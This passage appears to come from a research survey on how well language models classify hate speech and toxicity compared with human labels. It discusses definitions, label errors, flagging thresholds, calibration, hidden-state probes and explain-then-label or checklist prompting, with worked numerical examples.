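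Part of the effect comes from a definition's wording rather than its content. Llama scored 0.74 with the MHS definition and 0.71 with the basic one, although both contain the same four elements. This difference of about three points is larger than most of the gains and losses from supplying the dataset's definition.

Individual elements of the definition affected the errors they addressed. When the definition included exceptions, such as attacks on someone's opinions or personality, Mistral's error rate on harmless texts that look hateful fell from 35% to 23%. But Mistral also missed more of the hateful texts, so its overall score did not improve.

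Paschalides and colleagues ran a similar test on newer systems in HateDecide. They compared six decision-model configurations and CoPE, a model trained specifically to apply written policies, with and without the definition on four datasets. Adding the definition significantly increased agreement with the labels in 8 of the 28 comparisons (29%) and significantly reduced it in another 8. The other 12 were inconclusive. CoPE's agreement fell on three of the four datasets. The two GPT models always received the definition, so the test does not show how it affected them. The prompts with a definition also described the possible labels, which may account for some of the changes.

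The definition changed individual predictions even where it barely changed the score. For the decision models, it changed between 2.8% and 28% of predictions. On Dynamic, it changed 21% of the answers from a model based on Qwen3.5-4B, correcting the answers for 7% of the texts and introducing errors on 14%. The same model gained ten points on HateXplain. These systems evidently respond to a definition, but it doesn't reliably bring their answers closer to the dataset's labels.

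The models may misapply the definition, or they may apply it correctly to texts that the annotators labelled in some other way. Scores against the existing labels cannot distinguish between these two possibilities, as Paschalides and colleagues acknowledge. They propose labelling the same texts under several definitions, with a separate human label for each criterion.

### What annotators did with the definition

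Published definitions are often too short to determine the label. Khurana and colleagues checked six datasets' definitions for nine features, such as whether slurs, stereotypes or incitement to violence count as hate speech. HateXplain's definition covered only two of the nine, both about which groups can be targets. HateXplain's annotation instructions are unpublished, so Paschalides and colleagues had to borrow a definition from an older dataset with the same three categories. Annotators had to use their own judgement on any question the instructions left open.

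Even an explicit rule does not guarantee consistent labels. In MHS, a comment that calls men trash and disgusting is labeled "hate", but two others that call men trash are not. A model that applied the written rule consistently to all three would disagree with at least one label.

Khurana and colleagues tested how well classifiers reflect each dataset's written definition. They trained two BERT-style models on each dataset and ran them on a version of HateCheck extended with attacks on men and on white people. Classifiers trained on MHS failed to recognise attacks on men as hateful, although the MHS definition covers them. Classifiers trained on Dynamic did well on most features, but they labelled attacks on white people as hateful, which the Dynamic definition excludes. In Dynamic's training data, 746 texts containing the word "white" are hateful and 394 are not, and many of the hateful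 ones proclaim white superiority, so the classifiers probably learned to associate the word with hate.

The home advantage of trained classifiers may therefore come only partly from conventions that a platform would want them to learn.

Vidgen and colleagues observed the effect of annotators' habits in the second round of building the Dynamic dataset. A classifier did well when the same annotators had contributed to both the training and test texts, but its performance dropped substantially when the researchers kept some annotators' texts out of training. The annotators wrote the texts as well as labelling them, so the classifier may have learned their style as much as their judgement.

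Vidgen and colleagues took about half of each test set from annotators who had not contributed to the training set. HateDecide keeps this split, which may partly explain why GPT-6 Sol beat the trained classifier on Dynamic but not on HateXplain or MHS.

Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's performance varied widely between communities, even when it had each community's written rules. It identified 68% of the comments that moderators had removed from a Reddit community about films, but only 11% of those removed from one where people ask scientists questions. Moderators of the science community often need specialist knowledge that the rules cannot provide to decide whether a comment is acceptable.

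### Wrong labels and the limit they set

Some labels are simply mistakes. Suppose a test contains 1,000 posts, each either hateful or not, and 15% of the labels are wrong. A perfect judge disagrees with all 150 wrong labels and scores 85%. A judge who is right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the annotators', scores

0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78

where the second term covers posts on which both the judge and the label are wrong.

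A trained classifier can score higher than the perfect judge if the annotators' mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose 100 of the 150 wrong labels are on jokes like the spoons post, which the annotators took for harmless humour, and the other 50 are random slips. The classifier learns to call such jokes harmless. It cannot predict the slips, and it makes 30 mistakes of its own on the remaining posts.

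| | Posts | Perfect judge agrees with label | Trained classifier agrees with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 850 | 850 | 820 |
| Patterned mistakes | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Random slips | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 920 (92%) |

The classifier leads by seven points, although it is right about only 870 posts and the perfect judge is right about all 1,000. If all 150 mistakes had been random, the classifier could not have gained this advantage, because it would have had no pattern to learn. Label errors therefore explain a gap between trained and zero-shot models only if the errors are systematic.

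Much disagreement among annotators is closer to random. Imagine a post that 60% of potential annotators would call hateful. The majority of a random panel of three would call it harmless with a probability of

3 × 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4³ = 0.35

so about one panel in three would give it the opposite label. It would be misleading to call either label an error. Training annotators doesn't remove the problem. Vidgen and colleagues' trained annotators had an agreement score of 0.82 in the second round. It fell to 0.55 in the third, when they based their texts on real hateful posts and wrote more that were only implicitly hostile.

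When a model disagrees with a label, people who reread the comment sometimes side with the model. Two raters working with Kumar and colleagues reread 100 comments that GPT-4 had flagged and the dataset counted as harmless, and they agreed with GPT-4 on 28. They also reviewed GPT-3.5's errors on a Reddit community for world news, where the labels were moderators' decisions, and agreed with GPT-3.5 on 48% of its supposed false alarms. One of these was a crude personal insult that moderators had left up despite a rule against such attacks. A comment may stay up because no moderator saw it. In an earlier study that Kumar and colleagues cite, Reddit moderators said they would have removed 95% of the comments that an automated system had flagged and that were still online. Similarly, in the case discussed earlier, crowdworkers sided with ChatGPT over the labels of Latent Hatred.

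Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, propose using the quality of a model's explanation to find doubtful labels. Their score is the average of four parts, each between 0 and 1:

- whether the explanation states a verdict
- whether it quotes words from the post that affect the model's prediction
- whether it names a protected group
- whether these parts are consistent with the verdict

Hu and Lee's main example is a text from the Latent Hatred dataset that reads "hate white people." and is labeled "not hateful". Gemma-9B labeled it hateful, and its explanation received the full score of 1. Hu and Lee think the dataset's label is probably an oversight.

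That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Under a rule like Dynamic's, the label would be correct. The tweet could also have come from one of the dataset's white nationalist accounts, in which case those words may be the end of a complaint that other people hate white people. Three words are too little context for the model or a later reader to determine which explanation is right.

Another of their examples supports the dataset's label over the model's. A HateXplain post complains that people are already lying before noon, calling them a variant of a racial slur that is common in everyday speech among Black Americans. The post is labeled "not hateful". The model flagged it because of the slur, and its explanation received a high score. Under the definition that Paschalides and colleagues borrowed for HateXplain, everyday use of a slur within a group is not automatically hateful.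 The annotators may well have applied that convention, in which case the model's explanation was well argued but supported the wrong label.

Hu and Lee tested whether the score separates bad labels from bad predictions by asking three annotators with moderation experience to judge 600 texts along with GPT-4o's explanations. When the prediction and the label conflicted, the annotators preferred the prediction in 75% of cases where the explanation scored above 0.5, and the label in 77% of cases where it scored 0.5 or less.

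The result suggests that explanation scores could help a dataset's owners choose which labels to recheck, but it is weak evidence about which labels are wrong. The annotators saw the explanation when they judged the text, so it may have swayed them, as GPT-3's explanations swayed readers. The score also favours "hateful" answers, which can reach 1, while "not hateful" answers can reach only 0.75. A "not hateful" answer passes the consistency check only if the explanation names no protected group, so it cannot also earn credit for naming one.

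### Errors where the rule is clear

Different conventions and faulty labels don't explain the whole shortfall, because Claude Haiku 5.5 makes many mistakes even when it has the rule and the answer is obvious. Yue and Vance gave it the same question and definitions that the CivilComments raters had used, and it still flagged almost three times as many comments as the raters did. For example, it called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you", a distinction that no reasonable definition of toxicity would make.

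Yue and Vance found the same effect on a larger scale. They took replies that contained "you", came from deep within discussions, and were called toxic by fewer than a fifth of raters. Haiku flagged 28% of the originals and 20% of the same replies rewritten in the third person. Changing "they" to "you" in other harmless replies raised the share it flagged from 10% to 15%. The pronoun therefore causes some of the false alarms, though most remain after the rewrite.

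Disagreement among the raters does not explain this bias. Among comments that no rater had marked as toxic, insulting or anything similar, Haiku flagged 8% of those without "you" and 43% of those that used it four or more times. Telling the model that addressing someone is not toxic in itself didn't help. Replies deep in a discussion contain "you" more often, so the bias makes toxicity appear to rise with depth, and this false rise was about a fifth larger with the added instruction.

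No rater called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic. Haiku did, and many readers would agree that it is an insult, so the crowd's labels may be too lenient here. But Haiku accepted the version with "they", which is just as insulting to the person it describes, so Haiku is not applying a stricter standard consistently.

Haiku showed the same bias on other sites when asked a question that matched the dataset. On Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages, it flagged harmless comments containing "you" 3 to 8 percentage points more often than harmless comments without the word. Some of those datasets measure abuse or personal attacks, so their annotators had good reason to notice hostility towards the person addressed.

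Older models failed on even simpler cases. Melis and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B misclassified 94% of HateCheck's statements that oppose hate, such as "If you say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!" Such statements are clearly not hateful under HateCheck's rule, and its annotators agreed. In the world news community, about half of the comments that GPT-3.5 wrongly let through contained a personal or identity-based attack, even though two of the three rules in its prompt covered such attacks and hate speech.

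GPT-6 Sol scored a macro-F1 of 0.976 on HateCheck, so it rarely makes errors this basic there, and missing conventions and unreliable labels probably account for a larger part of its shortfall on real posts. This inference is limited because real posts are harder to interpret than HateCheck's short sentences, and a model may apply a rule correctly on HateCheck but misapply it to real posts.

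## The threshold between harmful and harmless

Even when a model and a dataset share a definition, the model needs a threshold for how much hostility is enough for the label, though it can explain a post without one. A model could write that the spoons post hints at theft, relies on a stereotype and is mild in tone, and all of this would be correct whichever label followed. Hy4 came close to this when it recognised dislike of a woman "based on gender" but judged it too mild to count. A model can set the threshold badly even if it understands every post.

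### How much the threshold matters

Imagine that a model scores 1,000 posts by how hateful they seem, and that 100 of them are hateful. The 100 posts with the highest scores include 70 of the hateful ones, and the top 270 include 90. The model could flag either group:

| | Flag the top 270 | Flag the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts caught | 90 | 70 |
| False alarms | 180 | 30 |
| Precision | 0.33 | 0.70 |
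| Recall | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| F1 for hateful posts | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.83 |

Both columns use the same ranking of the same posts. The 15-point difference in macro-F1 is about as large as GPT-5-chat's shortfall on HateXplain, so a badly placed threshold alone could in principle produce a gap of that size.

A threshold with a lower F1 is sometimes the better choice. Flagging 270 posts causes 150 more false alarms but 20 fewer misses than the threshold with the higher F1, so a platform should prefer it if a miss does more than 7.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. A prompt that contains only the question "Is this hateful?" includes neither the relative harm of these errors nor how common hateful posts are on the platform.

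### Flagging too much

Low precision is a poor sign of a low threshold, because precision also falls when harmful posts are rare. A better sign is the ratio of texts a model flags to texts labelled harmful, which equals recall divided by precision. This ratio is 2.7 for the first threshold in the example and 1.0 for the second. It was 2.9 for Claude Haiku 5.5 on CivilComments.

The excess of flags can also be small. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5-mini could replace human annotators by having it relabel HateBenchSet, a set of machine-written texts that people had labelled. The model called 748 harmless texts hateful (about 18% of the harmless texts) and 270 hateful texts harmless (about 7% of the hateful ones), so it flagged 1.1 texts for every hateful one. Its F1 score of 0.865 still matched that of the best classifier in the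 original study. On 900 newer machine-written texts, which the researchers labelled themselves, it again over-flagged, calling 58 harmless texts hateful and 19 hateful texts harmless.

The texts themselves may cause some of these errors. GPT-5-mini disagreed with the human labels on 29% of the texts by OPT, an old model, but on only 6% of those by GPT-3.5. Small models sometimes produced incoherent text, which is hard for anyone to label.

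Models flag far more on real chat messages. *ToxiTwitch* (2026) tested a Llama and a DeepSeek model on the chats of two streamers on the streaming site Twitch. The models found 81% to 90% of the toxic messages, but only 25% to 37% of their flags were correct. They flagged 2.4 to 3.6 messages for each one labelled toxic. The study attributes this to the models lacking information about each community's norms, so some of the excess may come from a different definition of toxicity rather than a low threshold.

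*Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026) found a similar pattern on 868 texts from a legal hate speech dataset. Models given only a prompt, including GPT-5 mini, typically had recall of 0.89 or more and precision between 0.28 and 0.37. Adding context to the prompt did not reliably help. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found similar results on single sentences, with recall often above 85% and precision often below 30%.

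Models may flag harmless texts because they react to the subject. In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tested three older models on implicit hate. They used equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts and put six labelled examples in each prompt. LLaMA-2 and Mixtral flagged too many harmless texts as hateful on two of the three datasets, Latent Hatred and SBIC (a collection of social media posts). Their false alarms included "vandals target black women Maryland home", which reports a crime without endorsing it. Zhang and colleagues argue that the models are misled when a text mentions a vulnerable group together with a troubling topic.

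But the wording of the question mattered at least as much for Mixtral. When asked to choose between "A: Yes" and "B: No", it labeled every SBIC post hateful. With the same wording, it flagged only 16% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about groups, and none of the harmless ones. When asked to fill in a blank with "hateful" or "neutral", it flagged 96% of the hateful ToxiGen texts. GPT-3.5 was more balanced and, with most wordings, flagged slightly too few texts.

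### Flagging too little

Newer models err both by flagging harmless content and by missing harmful content. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combines seven safety benchmarks into one test of about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. The items include toxic statements, requests to chatbots and descriptions of immoral acts, so the results cover more kinds of harm than hate speech. The last column is calculated from the other two.

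| | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Flags per harmful item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 1.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 24.9% | 0.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.6 |

Llama flagged as harmful a statement about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents. OLMo labeled "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur, as harmless. The two commercial models missed harmful content more often than they wrongly flagged harmless content, as GPT-4.1 did on code reviews.

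These tendencies are partly due to the answer format. Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in twelve combinations of model and benchmark. In four combinations, all involving Gemma or OLMo, the model went from flagging too much to flagging too little, or the reverse. These two models are evidently biased toward one letter, whatever the text. Rewording the instruction caused such a reversal in only one combination.

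A language model can also produce few false alarms and few misses. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) used one to check discussions among programmers. Only 7 of the 200 conversations the model flagged were harmless, and only 4 of the 4,800 it passed were toxic. It judged whole conversations, whereas most of the other tests use isolated posts. ToxiShield, a trained classifier based on BERT, flagged too much on GitHub because it reacted to single expressions of frustration.

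### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), for which researchers group answers by confidence and compare each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total number of answers. A model that is 95% confident in every answer but right only 65% of the time has an ECE of 0.30.

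If a model's probabilities are calibrated, the best threshold can be calculated. Flagging every post above 0.5 produces the fewest errors, but if a miss is 7.5 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold that minimizes harm is 1 / (1 + 7.5), or about 0.12. An uncalibrated model may make fewer errors at a threshold other than 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues measured confidence by asking the model to state it, by repeating the question and counting how often the answers agreed, and by reading the probability the model assigned to its answer. Each method gave scores within a narrow range, however difficult the dataset was. On Latent Hatred, LLaMA-2's agreement and answer probabilities were mostly above 0.9, although the model was often wrong.

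A low ECE can be misleading, though. Mixtral's answer probabilities on Latent Hatred were mostly between 0.5 and 0.7, close to its accuracy of 61%, so its ECE was only 0.048. A model that reported 61% confidence in every answer would have an even lower ECE, but nobody could tell from its confidence which answers to check.

All six general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison were overconfident. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It divides the log-odds of "flag" against "do not flag" by a constant, the temperature. Llama-3.1-8B needed a temperature of 9, which turns a probability of 99% into 62%.

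Dividing the model's log-odds by a constant makes its confidence match its accuracy more closely but leaves every label unchanged, because a probability above 50% stays above 50%. Llama would still flag 85% of the harmless items. Changing the labels requires moving the threshold, which is equivalent to adding a constant to the log-odds. Neither correction changes the order in which the model ranks the posts. Further training can also improve calibration if it rewards confidence that matches accuracy.

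### Information behind a yes or no

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how close the decision was, but the probability the model assigns to that answer gives some indication. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, this probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than two other measures of confidence did, for every model and dataset. Its AUC was between 0.89 and 0.96 on ToxiGen but only 0.64 to 0.67 on Latent Hatred, so it was a weak guide to which answers were wrong on difficult material.

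Hu found that if moderators review the half of the items on which Gemma-2-9B is least confident, the model's error rate on the other half is 8%, compared with 17% on all items. For OLMo, the same procedure lowers the error rate only from 32% to 25%.

Researchers cannot always obtain these probabilities. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) could measure how well the trained classifiers ranked posts, but it reports just precision and recall for GPT-5.1 because that model returned only labels. Researchers can instead ask such a model for a numerical rating, as Yue and Vance did with Haiku.

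An older method avoids the question altogether. Wang and Chang (2022), in *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference*, gave GPT-2 two instructions, one to write a text that contains toxicity and one to write a text that does not. They then measured how probable the post was as a continuation of each. If x is the post, x_t its word number t and y⁺ the toxic instruction, the score is

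s(y⁺) = Σ log p(x_t | y⁺, earlier words of x)

With s(y⁻) as the same sum for the non-toxic instruction, the probability that the post is toxic is

p(toxic | x) = e^s(y⁺) / (e^s(y⁺) + e^s(y⁻)).

If the spoons post were four times as probable after the toxic instruction, the result would be 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.80. The formula treats toxic and harmless posts as equally common. If only 10% of posts were toxic, Bayes' rule would lower the probability to 0.31, so this method also needs a suitable threshold.

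Wang and Chang attribute the method's advantage to "improved contrastiveness". The comparison lets the model distinguish toxic from harmless at every word of the post, rather than only at the "Yes" or "No" that answers a direct question. Predicting text is also closer to what GPT-2 learned in training than answering questions is. The table shows macro-F1 on three datasets, the last of which contains posts labelled for offensiveness.

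| | SBIC | HateXplain | Civility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Two instructions | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Two instructions with unlabelled example posts | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| List of offensive words | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

The plain method beat the direct question only on HateXplain. It led on all three datasets once its prompt included unlabelled posts from the dataset, but the direct question's prompt did not include them. Wang and Chang also chose the best wording they found for each dataset, and on HateXplain the plain method's score ranged from 0.39 to 0.54 depending on the wording alone. Using every word also lets irrelevant words affect the result. GPT-2 classified an automated alert about a failed login as toxic.

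These results are weak evidence about current models. GPT-2 was not trained to answer questions, and its direct answers were close to chance, so they were easy to beat.

### Classifiers on hidden states

Researchers can look for unused information more directly by examining a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. They train a small classifier, called a probe, on these numbers without changing the model.

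The most impressive early results are not reliable. In *LLMs and Finetuning*, Nasir, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on the last hidden layer of LLaMA and of Vicuna, a model derived from LLaMA, using 2,000 examples from each of nine datasets. The best F1 scores ranged from 0.96 to 1.0, but the team tested each classifier on the whole dataset, including the posts it had learned from. Reviewers thought some of the results were "too good to be true". Three months later, Nasir and colleagues could not reproduce them and attribute this to software updates.

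Classifiers trained on one dataset also scored between 0.95 and 1.0 on others, whereas DistilBERT lost up to 54 points when tested the same way. Reusing the training posts cannot explain those high scores. A possible explanation is that the template for the posts had a field for the answer. If that field contained the correct label, the classifier could read it from the hidden states.

Later results are more believable. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B that distinguished harmful from harmless texts with 90% accuracy, though this fell to 65% on texts unlike the training examples. In Hu's test, the same model's answers were right only 54% of the time. The two studies used different texts, so the gap between these figures does not measure how much information is missing from the answers, but it suggests that Llama's internal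 representations distinguish harmful from harmless texts better than its answers do.

*Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) compared a probe on NV-Embed, a language model adapted to represent the meaning of whole texts as numbers, with E5, a similar model that was fully trained on the labels. The probe scored about three points higher on ToxiGen, about the same on Latent Hatred, and lower on Dynamic and SBIC. Much of the information needed to match the labels was therefore available without changing NV-Embed's weights.

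A probe still needs labelled examples, and it learns the dataset's conventions from them, as any trained classifier does. If it succeeds, the hidden states contain features that predict those labels, but the model may not use them as its definition of hate. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) warns that probes also inherit the underlying model's biases and gaps.

### What a new threshold can repair

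In the example with 1,000 posts, moving the threshold raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.70, but 30 misses and 30 false alarms remained. Removing both kinds of error at once requires a better ranking of the posts.

When Yue and Vance matched the crowd's flag rate on CivilComments, agreement rose only a little, from 0.24 to 0.31 for Haiku and from 0.23 to 0.33 for Sonnet. The gain may not be due to the threshold alone, because they also changed the answer format and the definition of toxicity.

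The answer format matters because a threshold can only be moved if the answers are fine-grained enough. Haiku had four answers to choose from, ranging from "not toxic" to "very toxic". In 97% of trials that used 500 human labels to choose the best threshold, the choice was Haiku's original one. The next stricter threshold, which counts only comments rated "very toxic", would have caught just 6% of the toxic comments.

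Adding labelled examples to the prompt moves the threshold less predictably. *Not in My Backyard* (2025) compared the combined votes of six models with human labels on texts about homelessness. Without examples, the models found harmful generalisations in 4.3 percentage points more of the texts than people did. With examples, that gap grew to 6.8 points. The models also found opposition to having homeless people nearby more often than people did, but examples reduced that gap from 5.7 points to 2.8.

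A single threshold also cannot remove a bias towards particular words or groups. When Haiku flagged the same share of comments as the crowd, it still flagged harmless comments with four or more uses of "you" about five times as often as those with none. In the experiment by Wang and Song, changing only the group reversed Hy4's label for 10.5% of the hateful templates. With a lower threshold, GLM would miss fewer attacks on women but raise more false alarms about Black people.

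Choosing the threshold with the best overall score can hide a classifier's failure on texts about one group. Becker and colleagues chose thresholds this way for several trained classifiers, and nearly all of them failed on texts about gay people. Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but also wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one that called gay people awesome. The original study's results did not show this failure, and Becker and colleagues suspect that their own thresholds caused it.

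These errors can also spread to classifiers trained on a model's labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) found that false alarms from such classifiers were concentrated on TikTok comments about border control, more so than those from a classifier trained on human labels. The estimate is rough because only about 11 test comments were on that topic, and leaving those comments out changed macro-F1 by at most 0.004.

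Separate thresholds for each group or topic could correct some of these biases, but choosing them requires labelled posts from each one. Separate thresholds would not help where harmful and harmless posts about the same group receive the same scores.

Some posts are ambiguous without information the model lacks, such as a Twitch community's norms or the account behind a Latent Hatred tweet. Supplying that information does not guarantee a better label. Haiku's labels falsely showed toxicity rising by 1.29 percentage points with each level of reply. When Yue and Vance showed Haiku the comment that each reply was answering, the false rise grew to 1.59 points per level.

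## Asking for reasons or a checklist before the label

A new threshold only changes how a model's scores become labels. Explain-then-label is meant to improve the judgement itself, by having the model write down what a post means before labelling it. The rationale is that if models explain harmful content well, a good explanation should lead them to the right label.

The weak point is that many of the good explanations came from models that already knew the label. Without a supplied label, the model in the earlier invented example explains the spoons post correctly in only 31% of its answers. Suppose it then labels the post in the light of whatever it has written. The probability of "hateful" is 0.77 after the theft explanation and 0.09 after the harmless one, so overall it is

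0.31 × 0.77 + 0.69 × 0.09 = 0.30

which is the probability the model assigned before it wrote anything. The same holds for any model whose probabilities are consistent with one another. Explaining first can therefore change the average answer only if they are inconsistent, for example because writing out intermediate steps lets the model work out something it could not work out in one go. This often happens in arithmetic. Whether it happens with hate speech has to be tested.

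### Step-by-step prompts

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to reason step by step before it answers. Kumarage, Bhattacharjee and Garland (2024), in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate*, tested it on GPT-3.5 using HateCheck's test cases. One prompt asked for a bare yes or no, a second added context, and a third asked for a chain of thought. The model did worse with each successive prompt, though the researchers had expected it to do better.

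| | Accuracy | Hateful cases caught | Harmless cases passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.89 | 98% | 73% |
| With context | 0.84 | 85% | 82% |
| Chain of thought | 0.80 | 81% | 79% |

With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-3.5 stopped flagging some harmless cases, but the share of hateful cases it missed rose from 2% to 19%. A stricter threshold for flagging cannot fully explain this, because the context prompt did better than chain of thought on both harmless and hateful cases. Kumarage and colleagues suggest that a complicated prompt obscures the task, or that the model overlooks information in the middle of a long prompt, but they tested neither idea. They also counted refusals as "hateful", which favours any prompt that makes the model refuse more often. Kumar and colleagues also found no benefit from chain-of-thought prompting.

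Nghiem and Daumé got mixed results with two Llama 2 models, whose prompts defined the categories. Explaining first helped on HateCheck and HateXplain but hurt on Latent Hatred, both with its three main categories and with the six finer ones. The drop on Latent Hatred is disappointing because working out the meaning should matter most for coded language. Some of the difference may come from formatting, because the researchers picked a label at random whenever the output contained no valid one. Results on memes are just as uneven. For one model without task training, explaining first raised F1 from 59.8 to 65.9 on one dataset and lowered it from 65.2 to 59.4 on another.

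### Steps written for the task

Reasoning helped more reliably when people who knew the task wrote the steps. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets about Jews, Israel and antisemitism. Annotators using the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA) definition had labelled 17% of the tweets antisemitic. Every prompt let the model write some text before its label, so even the baseline was a brief form of explain-then-label. Adding "Let's think step by step" helped only some models.

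The guided prompt instead gave the model five steps:

1. Break the post into parts to see how the author writes.
2. Look for sarcasm, criticism, coded language, quotation and news reporting.
3. Decide whether the author is promoting antisemitism or drawing attention to it.
4. Compare the post with the IHRA definition and its examples.
5. Judge whether the author's attitude to Jews is favourable.

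Patel and colleagues had six of the models label each tweet 30 times and took the majority label. Compared with the plain step-by-step prompt, the guided prompt raised F1 for the antisemitic class by 0.03 to 0.13. The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, rose from 0.57 to 0.66. On an earlier version of the dataset it reached 0.73, slightly above the 0.70 another team reported for a version of GPT-3.5 trained to detect antisemitism.

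They then removed one step at a time. Steps 2, 3 and 5 mattered most. Breaking up the post helped only one model, and most models may have done slightly better without the reminder to apply the definition. The useful steps specified which distinctions to draw, such as the one between spreading a slogan and reporting it. A trained classifier learns such distinctions from labels, so the improvement probably comes from added information about the task as well as added reasoning. Patel and colleagues also designed the prompt on the dataset they tested it on, so it may help less on other data.

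### Reasoning models with thinking on and off

Newer reasoning models write out a long chain of thought without being asked. Many let users switch this "thinking" off, which allows a cleaner comparison. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* used Qwen3.5, an open model with 122 billion parameters, to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments, with and without thinking. The model's labels agreed with human ones in 80.3% of cases with thinking and 78.9% without. Thinking also made it flag slightly fewer comments, 30.6% instead of 32.0%.

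*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested Gemini, Claude and GPT models on a related task, recognising prompts written to attack an AI system. Every model had a lower F1 score with thinking than without. The test allowed only short reasoning, at most 1,024 tokens (word fragments) for Gemini and Claude and the "low" setting for GPT, so the results are weak evidence about longer reasoning.

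### Why reasons may not fix the label

If a model misreads a post in the first sentence of its explanation, the rest of the explanation tends to support the misreading, because each sentence builds on the earlier ones. For example, one tweet calls some event "another good reason" for white southerners to stop giving money to the NFL, the American football league. A model that Nghiem and Daumé had trained to write its explanation before the label called the NFL "a known hate group and ideology", then labelled the tweet "incitement", a category that includes praise for hate groups. The model had taken a phrase from the category's definition and wrongly applied it to the NFL, and the label followed logically from that mistake.

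*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found a similar pattern when four open reasoning models decided whether to comply with a request or refuse it. Once a model had written the first fifth of its reasoning, different continuations mostly led to the same decision, and the remaining reasoning largely justified that decision. Thinking made three of the models more willing to comply in general and one less willing, so it tended to trade one kind of error for another. None of the models consistently improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Refusing a request is a different decision from labelling someone else's post, so this is only indirect evidence about hate speech.

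An explanation can also be correct without determining the label. The label for "white men are trash" depends on whether a dominant group can be a target of hate speech, and an explanation of what the post means is unlikely to address that question.

Reasoning cannot supply missing facts either. The annotators of the antisemitism dataset could look at images, links and replies, while the models received only the text. Some of the models' explanations for tweets they missed included requests for more context, and Patel and colleagues agreed that those tweets could not be judged without it.

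Other errors are harder to excuse. Patel and colleagues examined 260 tweets that all eight models mislabelled with the guided prompt. A quarter were quotations or news reports, even though step 2 told the models to look for these. The models also flagged a tweet by a baseball fan who was sorry to have missed a giveaway night for Kiké Hernández, a player whose nickname resembles a slur for Jews.

### Two questions and a fixed rule

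A checklist gives the model less freedom. It must answer specific questions, and a separate rule turns the answers into a label. The simplest version asks whether a post targets a group and whether it is abusive, and calls it hateful only if both answers are yes. For the spoons post, the possible results include these:

| Does it target a group? | Is it abusive? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, Ruritanians | Yes, it hints that they steal | Hateful |
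| No, it is about one family | Yes, it hints that they steal | Not hateful |
| Yes, Ruritanians | No, it is a joke about cutlery | Not hateful |

When a checklist requires a "yes" to both of two questions, one wrong "no" makes the model miss a hateful post. If the model answers each question correctly for 90% of hateful posts, and its errors on the two questions are unrelated, it catches 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them.

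A wrong "yes" can flip the verdict in the other direction. "My idiot landlord has put up the rent for the Ruritanian family next door" is abusive, but towards the landlord. If the model mistakes the mention of Ruritanians for an attack on them, the post will be labelled hateful under the rule. Both answers have to be about the same target, and a model that answers each question separately can easily answer them about different ones.

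Paschalides and colleagues compared such split questions with a direct question on ten models. Both prompts contained the same definition, rule and descriptions of the possible answers, and differed only in the answer requested. On Dynamic, MHS and HateXplain, splitting significantly improved macro-F1 in 6 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 11. On HateCheck, splitting lowered the score for three models and raised it for none.

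Neither GPT model gained significantly on any dataset. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 6.4 points on MHS, and both models lost nearly 6 points on HateXplain. With split questions, they found more of the hateful posts but also flagged more posts that weren't hateful. This is probably because many merely offensive posts are rude and also involve a group, so the answer to both questions is yes even when a model asked for an overall verdict would not consider the post hateful.

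Some smaller models missed more hateful content when the question was split, because they wrongly answered "no" to parts of it. Decider caught 76% of HateCheck's hateful cases with the direct question and 17% with split questions. On Dynamic, where the rule also requires the hostility to be intentional, Laya's recall fell from 55% to 28%, most often because it answered that the hostility in a hateful text was not intentional.

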